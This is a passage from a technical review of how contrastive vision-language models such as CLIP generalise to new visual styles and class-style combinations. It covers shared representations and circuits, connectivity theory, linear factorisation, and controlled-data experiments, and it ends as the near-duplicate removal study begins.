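# Shared representations and shared circuits as the basis of generalisation in contrastive vision-language models

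## Contrastive training, kinds of generalisation and the sharing hypothesis

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors while an image and some other caption get dissimilar ones. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example, and Google DeepMind's SigLIP is another. Such models often recognise objects in visual styles that were rare in their training data or missing from it. For example, a model that learned what a dog looks like mostly from photographs may still label a pencil drawing of a dog correctly.

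One explanation is that the network processes a dog in much the same way whatever the style of the picture, so it can use what it learned from photographs on drawings too. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models on data with a controlled mix of styles. The explanation depends on what "the same way" means inside a network. We start with the training procedure because it constrains some parts of the network and leaves others free.

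### Training on image-caption pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The captions were the only supervision, and nobody sorted the images by object or style. The team first tried training the network to predict each caption word for word, which is hard because people describe the same picture in many ways. They then switched to the easier task of matching captions to images.

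The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the text encoder is a transformer. Each ends in a linear map into a common space. CLIP then scales every vector to length one, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them.

Training runs in batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a caption, and only $N$ of them are real. Write $x_i$ for the unit vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the unit vector of its caption. The loss, in the notation that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) use in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is

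$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for a given image, out of all captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for a given caption, out of all images in the batch. The loss is called symmetric because it uses both. The model learns $t$, the inverse of a "temperature", along with its other parameters. A larger $t$ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability.

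A batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. Suppose that at some point in training the cosines are these:

| | "a photo of a cat" | "a photo of a dog" | "a sketch of a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph of a cat | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| photograph of a dog | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| sketch of a cat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Let $t = 10$. For the photograph of a cat, the scaled scores are 5, 3 and 4, so its own caption gets a probability of $e^5/(e^5+e^3+e^4) \approx 0.67$ and the loss is $-\log 0.67 \approx 0.41$. For the caption "a sketch of a cat", the scaled scores in the last column are 4, 1 and 4. The sketch ties with the cat photograph, so it gets a probability of only 0.49 and the loss is 0.72, the largest of the six. The average of all six losses is about 0.31, compared with $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for a model that guesses at random.

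A training step adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal of the table and lower the rest. In this batch much of the pressure falls on the tie: it drives the cat photograph away from the words "a sketch of a cat". Both pictures show a cat, and still the loss rewards a difference between them, because the caption mentions the style. Had both captions read "a picture of a cat", the model would have gained nothing by telling the two styles apart. The wording of captions therefore influences how much style the final vectors carry. (The loss would still have counted the crossed pairings as errors. It assumes that a caption never fits any image but its own, and Zhai and colleagues concede that this is often untrue.)

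CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image's correct caption competed with 32,767 wrong ones. SigLIP's loss replaces this competition with a sigmoid that treats each pairing of an image with a caption as a separate yes-or-no decision. Both losses take only the encoders' final vectors as input, and neither constrains how an encoder computes them.

### Zero-shot classification

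A trained CLIP model has no built-in list of classes. To use it as a classifier, Radford and colleagues insert each class name into a short sentence, or prompt, such as "A photo of a dog." They then encode each prompt and pick the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The text vectors replace the learned weights in the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

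A bare class name makes a poor prompt. Captions on the web seldom consist of one word, and "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete. A single sentence also ties the class to whatever else that sentence mentions. So the team averages over many templates, 80 of them for ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 classes. If $T$ is the set of templates, $\tau_c$ the template $\tau$ with class name $c$ filled in, and $g$ the text encoder with its scaling to length one, the weight vector for class $c$ is

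$$
w_c = \frac{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau\in T} g(\tau_c)}{\left\|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau\in T} g(\tau_c)\right\|}
$$

and the prediction for an image with vector $x$ is the class with the largest $x\cdot w_c$. Kempf and colleagues add templates such as "a clipart of a" and "a quickdraw of a", so that the average runs over styles as well. The aim is a vector for the object itself, with the style averaged out. A sketch of a dog then counts as recognised if its vector lies closer to the averaged dog vector than to that of any other class on the list. The list matters. Two classes make for an easier test than several hundred, and a wrong class can only win if somebody put it on the list.

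The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading. In older computer vision work, it referred to object categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it for datasets that the model has not trained on, even if they contain familiar categories such as dogs, which certainly appear often in CLIP's training data. They note that on many benchmarks a zero-shot score measures robustness to a change in the kind of image more than the ability to perform a new task.

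### Domain generalisation and compositional generalisation

A domain is a group of images in one visual style, such as photographs, sketches or clipart. A model might be trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, then tested on sketches of dogs, which were absent from its training data. Classifying them correctly would be an example of compositional generalisation, which Kempf and colleagues define as accurate classification of any new combination of classes and domains that appeared in training only in other pairings.

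If we also remove the cat sketches from the training data, the model has no experience of sketches at all, and success on the same test images would be domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe the goal as good prediction on distributions that differ from those in training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) defines the task formally. The model is given $M$ training domains, each a sample of images and labels from its own distribution $P_j(X,Y)$, and must learn a function that predicts well on a test domain different from all $M$. In a grid with a row for every class and a column for every domain, compositional generalisation means filling in missing cells of a column, while domain generalisation means filling in an entire missing column.

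The compositional task may not be easier, even though the model has at least some sketches to learn from, for a reason covered below among the rival explanations.

Both definitions depend on knowing what the training data contained. When that data is 400 million images from the web, no one can be sure that it included no sketches of dogs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* raises a related concern about the usual benchmarks. The formal definition doesn't mention pretrained weights, and starting from them may leak information about the test domain into the evaluation. Clean tests therefore need images with known classes and styles.

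Several of the studies that bear on the sharing question use DomainNet, which Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. It has about 0.6 million images of 345 everyday classes in six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, "quickdraw", real photographs and sketches. For every domain except quickdraw, the team typed a class name and a domain name into image search engines ("aeroplane painting", for example). Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results, and the team kept an image only if both annotators assigned to it agreed, which left 423,500 of 1.2 million images. The quickdraw images come from players of the online game "Quick, Draw!", whose pen strokes the team converted into complete drawings, 500 for each class. Most are bare doodles. In the searched domains, there are around 510 photographs per class,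 roughly 220 each of paintings and sketches, and 150 each of clipart images and infographics.

Every class in DomainNet occurs in every domain, so an experimenter can hold out any combination of class and domain, or a whole domain, for testing. Its closest predecessors were much smaller. PACS, which also covers several styles, has 7 classes and about 10,000 images. Peng and colleagues built DomainNet for domain adaptation, a more lenient problem in which the model may train on unlabelled images from the test domain. The dataset has no captions, so anyone who wants to train CLIP on it must write some, usually from templates. Because most of the images come from search engines, a model pretrained on web data may well have been trained on some of them already.

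The grid's 345 classes and six domains form 2,070 combinations from only 351 components. This matters for compositional generalisation because a network that handled classes and domains separately could do without examples of most combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* describes the same advantage: a model that treated new inputs as compositions of learned parts could map a rare observation to common concepts.

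### Features, representations and circuits

As an image passes through the encoder, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the image's representation at that layer. The last layer's representation is the final embedding, the vector that CLIP compares with text. The representations from all earlier layers are called intermediate representations.

A feature is a recognisable property of the input that something in a representation responds to, such as a floppy ear, fur, or a black outline on white. In the simplest case, a single neuron would represent a feature. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of methods for analysing the internals of networks, defines features as directions in activation space.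 The simplest example of a shared feature would be a neuron that responds to one concept in photographs, paintings and line drawings.

Features reveal what information a layer holds, but not how the network extracted that information or whether it uses it, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out. Answering those questions requires circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, drawn as a graph, that does most of the computation for a given prediction. Its nodes are neurons or features, and its edges are the connections between them. A circuit for "dog" might run from edge and texture detectors through ears and snouts to something that responds to a dog's head. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, above all *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons.

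There is no single standard method for finding the circuit for a class, so two papers that describe a "dog circuit" may mean quite different objects. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), a study of an older image classifier, measures the strength of an edge between two neurons by the weight between them, and the strength of an edge between two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ by $n_1 W n_2^{\top}$, where $W$ is the weight matrix. But a large weight means little if the two features are rarely active on the same image. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which extracts class circuits from vision transformers, therefore adjusts each weight by how often its two features fire together. It then starts from seed features for the class and works backwards, adding the most strongly connected upstream features until no more qualify. Kempf and colleagues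 use single neurons as nodes and rank them by their effect on the prediction.

### Where sharing can occur

Sharing means that the network uses the same features, representational structure or circuits for the same class in different domains. Researchers can look for it in the final embedding, the intermediate layers or the circuits, and may find it in one but not another.

An encoder could process photographs and sketches in two separate pathways that meet only at the last layer. Training on cat photographs and cat sketches can bring both to nearly the same output vector, even though their representations differ at every earlier layer. The loss permits this because it depends only on the final vectors. Kempf and colleagues likewise warn that aligned embeddings do not imply aligned computations.

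The opposite can happen too. An encoder might recognise cats using the same features in every style, then add information about style near the end because captions mention style. Its final vectors for sketches and photographs would then lie in separate regions, even though they share nearly all the earlier processing.

Two domains can have similar intermediate representations but separate circuits. For example, a layer might have two blocks of neurons, with photographs activating only the left block and sketches only the right. In both blocks, cats and dogs produce similar patterns and tractors produce a very different one. A measure that compares which classes lie near each other would rate the two domains as identical, while one that compares which neurons are active would find no overlap. Conversely, two circuits can use the same neurons with different activations, because a circuit specifies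 which units matter, not the values they take. Finding sharing in one of these places therefore doesn't establish it in the others, and a claim that a model "shares representations" should specify where.

### The sharing hypothesis

More precisely, the hypothesis is about the image encoder's intermediate features and circuits. When the training data has no examples of a class in a particular domain, the encoder can recognise the class there only if it processes that domain with features and circuits that it also uses for domains where the class did appear.

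To see why, suppose the earlier model, trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, has a separate pathway for sketches in its image encoder. Only sketches activate that pathway, so only sketches change its weights, and every sketch in training shows a cat. The pathway can become very good at recognising drawn cats, but it gets no information about drawn dogs. The many photographs of dogs do not help because they change other weights. The text encoder supplies a vector for "dog", but training never matches a drawing to that vector. Captions about dogs affect the sketch pathway only as wrong answers for sketches of cats.

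With a common pathway, by contrast, the early layers learn from sketches of cats how to detect ears, snouts and tails in pencil lines. The later layers learn from photographs of dogs which ears, snouts and tails belong to a dog. The model can combine these abilities to recognise a sketch of a dog, even though no training image required both together.

The argument is close to a tautology when the pathways are completely separate. Real networks are unlikely to divide so cleanly, and Kempf and colleagues defend the hypothesis that generalisation needs *sufficient* sharing, which is a matter of degree. The argument does not establish how much sharing is sufficient, or in which layers. It also implies only that sharing is necessary for generalisation, not that sharing guarantees it. A common pathway that relies heavily on fur texture will still fail on a line drawing that has none. The argument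 applies less directly to domain generalisation. If there are no sketches in training, there is no sketch pathway, and the question becomes whether the pathways that formed for photographs, paintings or clipart respond usefully to an unfamiliar style. Training on many domains might help, since a pathway that already serves several styles is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one.

### Rival explanations

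A model can also get the right answer without transferring anything between styles. If the training data contain a near-duplicate of a test image, perhaps the same drawing at another size or a close imitation, the model can simply match the new picture to the old one. According to Kempf and colleagues, researchers suspected early on that such matching explained much of CLIP's success. In the running example, this would mean that the training data already contained sketches of dogs. One can test for this by removing the near-duplicates and retraining the model. Its accuracy should fall if it relied on recall, but hold up if it relied on processing shared between styles.

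Poor accuracy on new combinations does not by itself show that a model lacks shared features, because a bias towards seen classes can also cause it. Every sketch in the example's training data shows a cat, so a model can lower its loss by learning that sketches are cats. It may then detect the snout in a drawing of a dog and still classify the drawing as a cat, because it treats the style as evidence for the classes that appeared in that style during training. This is why training on a few sketches could conceivably do more harm than training on none, even in a model with thoroughly shared features. If this bias is the cause, the wrong answers should be classes seen in that style, and the errors should become rarer when the training sketches show only objects that are not on the list of possible answers.

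It is also uncertain whether sharing causes better accuracy. Kempf and colleagues hold that there is little sharing when a domain's images have few visual properties in common with images from other domains. A doodle of a few strokes, for example, has no fur, no shading and often no correct proportions. If so, the lack of common visual properties could lower both sharing and accuracy, and the two would correlate across domains even if sharing did not itself improve accuracy. Ruling this out would require changing the amount of sharing while keeping the images the same.

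## Theory: what must be shared for a class to carry over to a new domain

The pathway argument explains why generalisation requires some sharing, but not how much or what kind. Mathematical work gives more precise conditions, but none of it covers what happens inside the encoder. The earlier results concern the training images and how similar they are across domains. These results predate the sharing hypothesis, and most describe contrastive learning on images alone. Later results concern the geometry of the final embedding.

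### Connectivity between classes and domains

Image-only contrastive learning pairs two altered copies of the same image, rather than an image and a caption. The encoder learns to give these copies similar vectors and to give copies of different images dissimilar ones. The alterations, called augmentations, include cropping, recolouring and blurring. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied why such an encoder helps a classifier trained on one domain work on another. They pretrained the encoder on unlabelled images from two domains, say photographs and sketches, then trained a classifier on labelled photographs only and tested it on sketches. In this setup, called domain adaptation, the encoder trains on sketches of dogs, but without labels identifying them as dogs.

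Their explanation starts from the fact that augmentations blur categories. A crop may keep as little as 8% of a picture, perhaps a single ear, and removing the colour from a photograph brings it closer to a pencil drawing. An altered photograph of a dog can therefore look much like an altered sketch of one. Shen and colleagues describe this with a graph. Every image is a node, and the weight of the edge between two images is the probability that both arise as altered copies of one original. There are four kinds of weight, three of which they call connectivities:

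- $\alpha$, across domains: same class, different domain
- $\beta$, across classes: same domain, different class
- $\gamma$, across both: different class and different domain
- $\rho$, for images that agree in class and domain

Their condition for transfer is

$$
\rho > \max(\alpha,\beta) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(\alpha,\beta) > \gamma .
$$

An augmentation must be less likely to change class and domain together than to change either one alone. A photograph of a dog should have more in common with a sketch of a dog, and with a photograph of a cat, than with a sketch of a cat.

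Four images are enough to show why this works. Let the relative weights be $\rho=10$, $\alpha=4$, $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=1$:

| | cat photo | dog photo | cat sketch | dog sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat photo | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| dog photo | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| cat sketch | 4 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| dog sketch | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

For one version of the contrastive loss, the best possible encoder can be calculated exactly. If it outputs three numbers per image, those numbers come from the three eigenvectors of this table with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern of pluses and minuses over the four images, and its eigenvalue measures how well the pattern fits the weights. The class pattern is plus for cats and minus for dogs. Its eigenvalue is the sum of the top row's weights to cats minus the sum of its weights to dogs, which gives $10-3+4-1=10$.

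| Pattern | cat photo | dog photo | cat sketch | dog sketch | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma = 18$ |
| class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma = 10$ |
| domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma = 8$ |
| mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta = 4$ |

The encoder keeps the constant, class and domain patterns and drops the mixed one. A classifier trained on the two photographs can use only the class coordinate, since the other two coordinates are the same for both photographs. A sketch has the same class coordinate as a photograph of the same class, so the classifier also classifies sketches correctly.

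If $\alpha$ is instead smaller than $\gamma$, with $\rho=10$, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=2$, the class pattern falls to 6, below the domain pattern at 10 and the mixed pattern at 8, and the encoder drops it. The two photographs then differ only in the mixed coordinate, which has the opposite sign for sketches, so the classifier labels every photograph correctly and every sketch incorrectly.

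Shen and colleagues extend the result to many classes and to random graphs in which each kind of edge occurs with its own probability. In this model, the error on the new domain shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images per class and domain, and it shrinks faster the more $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exceed $\gamma$. They acknowledge that the model is "highly stylized".

### Sharing is not invariance

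Traditional domain adaptation methods try to make features domain-invariant, so that an image's domain cannot be predicted from its features. Domain-adversarial networks (DANN), for instance, train the encoder to make a second network fail at predicting the domain. In the four-image example, the encoder instead keeps the domain information. It encodes style in one coordinate and class in another, and the class carries over because the two coordinates are separate.

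Real encoders behave similarly. Shen and colleagues pretrained with SwAV, a contrastive method, on a cleaned version of DomainNet with 40 classes and four domains. A linear classifier on the resulting features could tell two domains apart with about 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN features, and two classes apart with 7% error. Although SwAV kept the style information, it was nearly as accurate as DANN on the new domain, averaging 44.9% against 45.8% with the same augmentations. Ordinary supervised training with those augmentations averaged 37.7%.

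The team also trained separate class readouts on each domain and compared their directions. On DomainNet, readouts for the same class in two domains had an average cosine similarity of 0.19, so the direction for a class is only partly the same in both. Class and domain readouts had a similarity below 0.02, which makes them nearly orthogonal, as the theory predicts. On Living-17, an animal benchmark whose "domains" are different subgroups of each class, the similarity for matching classes was 0.40.

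Invariance also does not guarantee transfer. An encoder could give sketches of dogs the same vectors as photographs of cats, and sketches of cats the same vectors as photographs of dogs. The domains would be indistinguishable, and every sketch would get the wrong label. Shen and colleagues construct a small dataset on which an encoder that fully satisfies the DANN objective makes this kind of mistake on a third of the test images. A large distance between the vectors of photographs and sketches is therefore no evidence against the hypothesis that the two domains share class features.

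### Testing the condition on real images

To estimate a connectivity, Shen and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish two groups of augmented images, such as dog photographs and dog sketches. The more errors it makes on test images, the more connected the groups are. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, applied the same method to two datasets from practice. In iWildCam the task is to identify 182 animal species in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, and each camera counts as a domain. In Camelyon17 the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides, and the domains are hospitals. The estimates, as percentage error, are:

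| Dataset | Across domains ($\alpha$) | Across classes ($\beta$) | Across both ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (Shen and colleagues) | 27.4 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| Living-17 (Shen and colleagues) | 36.6 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Camelyon17 (Qu and Xie) | 16.0 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
| iWildCam (Qu and Xie) | 11.6 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The condition holds for every dataset except iWildCam, where $\beta$ is slightly below $\gamma$. Contrastive pretraining barely helped there, raising the F1 score on unseen cameras, averaged over species, from 30.4 to 31.2. On Camelyon17 it raised accuracy at unseen hospitals from 65.2% to 91.4%. Qu and Xie conclude that the augmentations used in pretraining connect the domains of some datasets better than those of others. They then connected the iWildCam domains by hand, adding a fine-tuning step with animals pasted onto backgrounds from other cameras, and results on unseen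 cameras improved.

The failed comparison may still not explain the failure. The gap between 7.1 and 7.6 is small for an average over 15 pairs of groups, and the evidence from DomainNet points the other way. Shen and colleagues fitted transfer accuracy on 12 pairs of domains with the formula $(\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9}(\beta/\gamma)^{2.7}$, which explained 78% of the variation. The exponents give $\alpha/\gamma$ far more weight than $\beta/\gamma$, and judged by $\alpha/\gamma$, iWildCam (1.5) should transfer better than Camelyon17 (1.05). Two exponents fitted to 12 points on one dataset may well not apply to others, but the simple ratios are clearly not enough to predict which datasets will benefit.

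An intervention gives firmer support for the role of $\alpha$. On part of Living-17, Shen and colleagues pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which are least able to connect the domains. Accuracy on the new domain was 4% to 16% lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

### A weaker condition

*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proved that transfer does not require $\beta$ to be large, as long as images from different domains are more connected when they share a class than when they don't.

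We can see a hint of this in the four-image example. Let $\rho=10$, $\alpha=4$, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=2$, which makes $\beta$ too small to meet the original condition. The eigenvalues are 11 for class, 7 for the mixed pattern and 5 for domain, and the encoder drops the domain pattern. A classifier trained on photographs then relies on both the class and mixed coordinates, which agree for photographs but conflict for sketches. Its score for a cat is $11+7=18$ on the photograph and $11-7=4$ on the sketch, so it still labels the sketch correctly, but by a much smaller margin.

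In the general theorem, $T_i$ stands for the images of class $i$ in the new domain and $S_j$ for those of class $j$ in the labelled domain. For an image $x$, write $\phi(x,S_j)$ for the share of its total edge weight that leads to $S_j$. The main assumption is

$$
\min_i \min_{x\in T_i} \phi(x,S_i) \;\ge\; c\,\max_{i\ne j}\max_{x\in T_i}\phi(x,S_j),
$$

where $c$ is a sufficiently large constant, for which 8 works. Every dog sketch must have several times as much connection to dog photographs as any sketch has to photographs of the wrong class. The connection itself can be weak, so the domains may be far apart. The theorem also assumes a particular readout, built from the average vector of each class and a correction for how the features vary together.

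The change matters because transfer can work in both directions of the grid. A cat-or-dog classifier trained on photographs can work on sketches, and a photograph-or-sketch classifier trained on dogs can work on cats. An earlier theory of a different algorithm required $\alpha>\beta$, which allows the transfer between styles but rules out the transfer between animals. HaoChen and colleagues compare $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only with $\gamma$, not with each other, so their condition covers both cases.

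iWildCam meets the weaker condition in its rough form, since 11.6 exceeds 7.6. It falls well short of a factor of 8, however, so the theorem in this form promises nothing about it. (The estimates are classifier errors, not shares of edge weight, and allow only a loose comparison.)

### What captions add

In CLIP's training, captions can connect domains that look nothing alike. A photograph and a doodle whose captions both contain "dog" are linked through the text even if no crop of one resembles any crop of the other. Shen and colleagues found results consistent with this when they measured connectivity on DomainNet by fine-tuning CLIP instead of training a classifier from scratch. They estimated $\alpha$ at 4.6%, $\beta$ at 1.4% and $\gamma$ at 0.5%, so CLIP confused two styles of one object more often than two objects in one style. The classifier trained from scratch had shown the reverse.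 They suggest that captions may describe the class more fully than the style.

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) analysed image-caption training directly and identified two mechanisms behind its robustness. One is intra-class contrasting, in which the loss separates images of the same class whose captions differ. In the batch worked through earlier, for example, the loss pushed a photograph of a cat away from the words "a sketch of a cat". An ordinary classifier isn't trained to tell two cats apart, so it can rely on whatever property most cats in the training set share, such as a sofa in the background. Intra-class contrasting lets the model also learn features that vary widely between cats.

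In inter-class feature sharing, details that captions mention for one class help the model learn other classes. If captions of cats mention pencil lines, for instance, the model can learn pencil lines as a property separate from cats and recognise them in a picture of a dog, even if no caption of a dog mentioned them. Xue and colleagues show theoretically that richer captions improve robustness.

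This kind of sharing differs from the one in the sharing hypothesis, which concerns one class across several domains. The two complement each other, because a model that has learned from cats what pencil lines look like is less likely to treat those lines as part of what makes a cat. The theory also predicts that, in controlled experiments, captions containing only the class name will provide little of the information both mechanisms need.

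### Linear factorisation

In the four-image example each vector turned out to be the sum of a part for the class and a part for the domain. This structure is called linear factorisation. With $u_c$ for class $c$ and $v_d$ for domain $d$, the embedding of the combination is

$$
z_{c,d} = u_c + v_d .
$$

With more than two concepts, the sum has one vector for each. Suppose that an encoder assigns these vectors to the three combinations in training:

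- photograph of a cat: $(1,0,0)$
- photograph of a dog: $(0,1,0)$
- sketch of a cat: $(1,0,1)$

The step from photograph to sketch is $(0,0,1)$. If the embedding is linearly factorised, the same step applies to dogs, so a sketch of a dog lies at $(0,1,0)+(0,0,1)=(0,1,1)$. A readout for "dog" with weights $(-1,1,0)$ gives both cat images a score of $-1$ and the dog photograph a score of $+1$. The sketch of a dog also scores $+1$, so the readout classifies it correctly without having been trained on any sketches of dogs.

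In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) build on their 2025 result that linearly factorised representations are sufficient for compositional generalisation. In the earlier work, learning the readout required every concept value to appear in at least two combinations, for example each class in two domains and each domain with two classes. Linear factorisation is a strong assumption, because the encoder must already place unseen combinations where the sum of their concept vectors predicts.

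The 2026 paper's algebra shows that a learner needs a set of combinations from which it can work out every class step and every domain step. The number of combinations per value does not determine whether a set is sufficient. Suppose that cats and dogs appear only in photographs and sketches, and horses and cows only in paintings and clipart. Every value then occurs twice, but no image links the two groups, so the learner cannot tell how much of the difference between a cat photograph and a horse painting is due to the animal. In the three-image example, dogs occur in only one domain, and that is enough. For DomainNet, the minimum is $345+6-1=350$ of the 2,070 combinations, for example every class in photographs and one class in each of the other five styles.

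Even then, ordinary training may produce the wrong readout. Change the step from photograph to sketch to $(2,0,1)$, so that it also moves the embedding in the direction that marks cats. The cat sketch now lies at $(3,0,1)$ and the dog sketch at $(2,1,1)$, and the embedding is still perfectly factorised. Training on every image except the dog sketch still gives the weights $(-1,1,0)$, because the cat sketch is too far from the boundary to influence it. The dog sketch scores $-2+1=-1$, so the readout classifies it as a cat. A readout with weights $(-1,1,2)$ would classify all four images correctly, but the training data give no reason to prefer it. This problem could not arise in the original example, because the class step and the style step were at right angles.

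### Why stable transfer forces this geometry

Uselis and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction. Under certain conditions, a model that generalises compositionally must have both linear factorisation and right angles. They train linear readouts on part of the grid, keeping the encoder fixed, and impose three requirements.

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concept values, the readouts assign some region of the embedding space to it.
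- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted training set classify every combination correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on two different permitted sets give the same probabilities at every point.

The theorem covers $k$ concepts with two values each, and readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The permitted training sets are either all sets of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, or all sets made up of one anchor combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in exactly one concept. With two concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, as in the cat-and-dog example. The theorem then implies that the four embeddings form a rectangle.

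The proof starts from the known fact that, if a flat boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent converges towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on each side. We scale the scores so that these nearest examples get $+1$ and $-1$.

If we leave out the dog sketch, the dog photograph is the only dog, so it must be the nearest example on its side and scores exactly $+1$. Leaving out any other image likewise makes the remaining image of that class its only example, which scores exactly $+1$ if it is a dog and $-1$ if it is a cat. By stability all four readouts are the same, so both dogs score exactly $+1$ and both cats exactly $-1$ on the same readout. Style therefore has no effect on the class score, and by the same reasoning class has no effect on the style score.

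The weights of the class readout point along the shortest line between the two sides. With the dog sketch left out, this line runs from the dog photograph to some point $y$ on the segment between the two cats. With the cat sketch left out, it runs from the cat photograph to some point $y'$ on the segment between the two dogs. Both lines belong to the same readout, so they have the same length and opposite directions, and $y+y'$ therefore equals the sum of the two photographs' vectors. The style readout scores photographs $+1$ and sketches $-1$. It scores the midpoint of the two photographs $+1$, and this is also the midpoint of $y$ and $y'$. Neither point can score above $+1$, so both must score exactly $+1$. On each segment, only the photograph has that score, so $y$ is the cat photograph and $y'$ is the dog photograph.

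The step from cat to dog among photographs is therefore perpendicular to the class boundary, and the readout fixes its length. The same holds among sketches, so the two steps are identical and the embedding is linearly factorised. Moving from photograph to sketch leaves the class score unchanged, so the style step is perpendicular to the class step, and the four embeddings form a rectangle. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that such a rectangle guarantees stable transfer in this setting.

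Such a structure can fit in few dimensions. Linear readouts for $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions, regardless of how many values each concept has, so in principle two dimensions could represent all of DomainNet's classes and styles.

Each assumption limits what the theorem implies about CLIP. The restriction to linear readouts is the mildest, because zero-shot classification compares image vectors with one fixed vector per class. But those vectors come from the text encoder and are not retrained on different parts of the grid of concept combinations. The restriction to a binary grid is bigger. For concepts with more than two values, the team adopts the analogous structure as a natural extension rather than deriving it from the three requirements. Exact stability is the most demanding assumption, and the team calls it an idealisation. Without it the conclusion fails. The team constructs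 embeddings that linear readouts classify perfectly even though sums of class and style vectors account for only about a third of the variation. A model can therefore classify every combination correctly without a factorised embedding. Pretrained CLIP and SigLIP models have a factorised structure only in part, as the section on large pretrained models describes.

### From the final embedding to the inside of the network

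None of these theories requires shared circuits. The necessity theorem takes the encoder as given and constrains only its output, so even the encoder with two separate pathways could meet every condition.

The connectivity theory goes further by letting its ideal encoder assign any vector to any image, like a lookup table with one entry per picture. A lookup table has no intermediate layers and no computation that two images could share, yet class labels still transfer from photographs to sketches. This transfer comes entirely from connections in the data, and it is possible because the training set includes unlabelled sketches of dogs.

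In compositional generalisation, the tested combination is absent from the training data. If no sketch of a dog appears in training, a lookup table has no entry for one, but an encoder still computes a vector for it using weights shaped by other images. The necessity theorem specifies where that vector must lie for transfer to be stable. Testing whether an encoder trained without the combination puts the vector there requires experiments that control the training data.

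## Experiments that control which domains and combinations are in the training data

Researchers control CLIP's training data in two ways. Some remove images from a web-scale dataset, which keeps the training realistic but leaves some doubt about what the remaining images contain. Others build a smaller dataset from images with known classes and styles, so that they can leave out only one combination, such as sketches of lions.

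### Removing near-duplicates

The removal experiments began as a test of whether CLIP recognises sketches because it has trained on near-copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They first halved it to 199 million pairs by dropping images that closely resembled others in the collection. One of their main test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains about 50,000 sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured the similarity between two images by the cosine between an existing CLIP model's vectors for them.

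By this measure, 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set, which is almost all photographs. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches with nothing close to them in LAION to up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate there. This correlation doesn't prove that the near-duplicates cause the higher accuracy, because an unusual drawing may be both hard to match and hard to recognise. The team therefore removed the near-duplicates from the training data and trained CLIP again.

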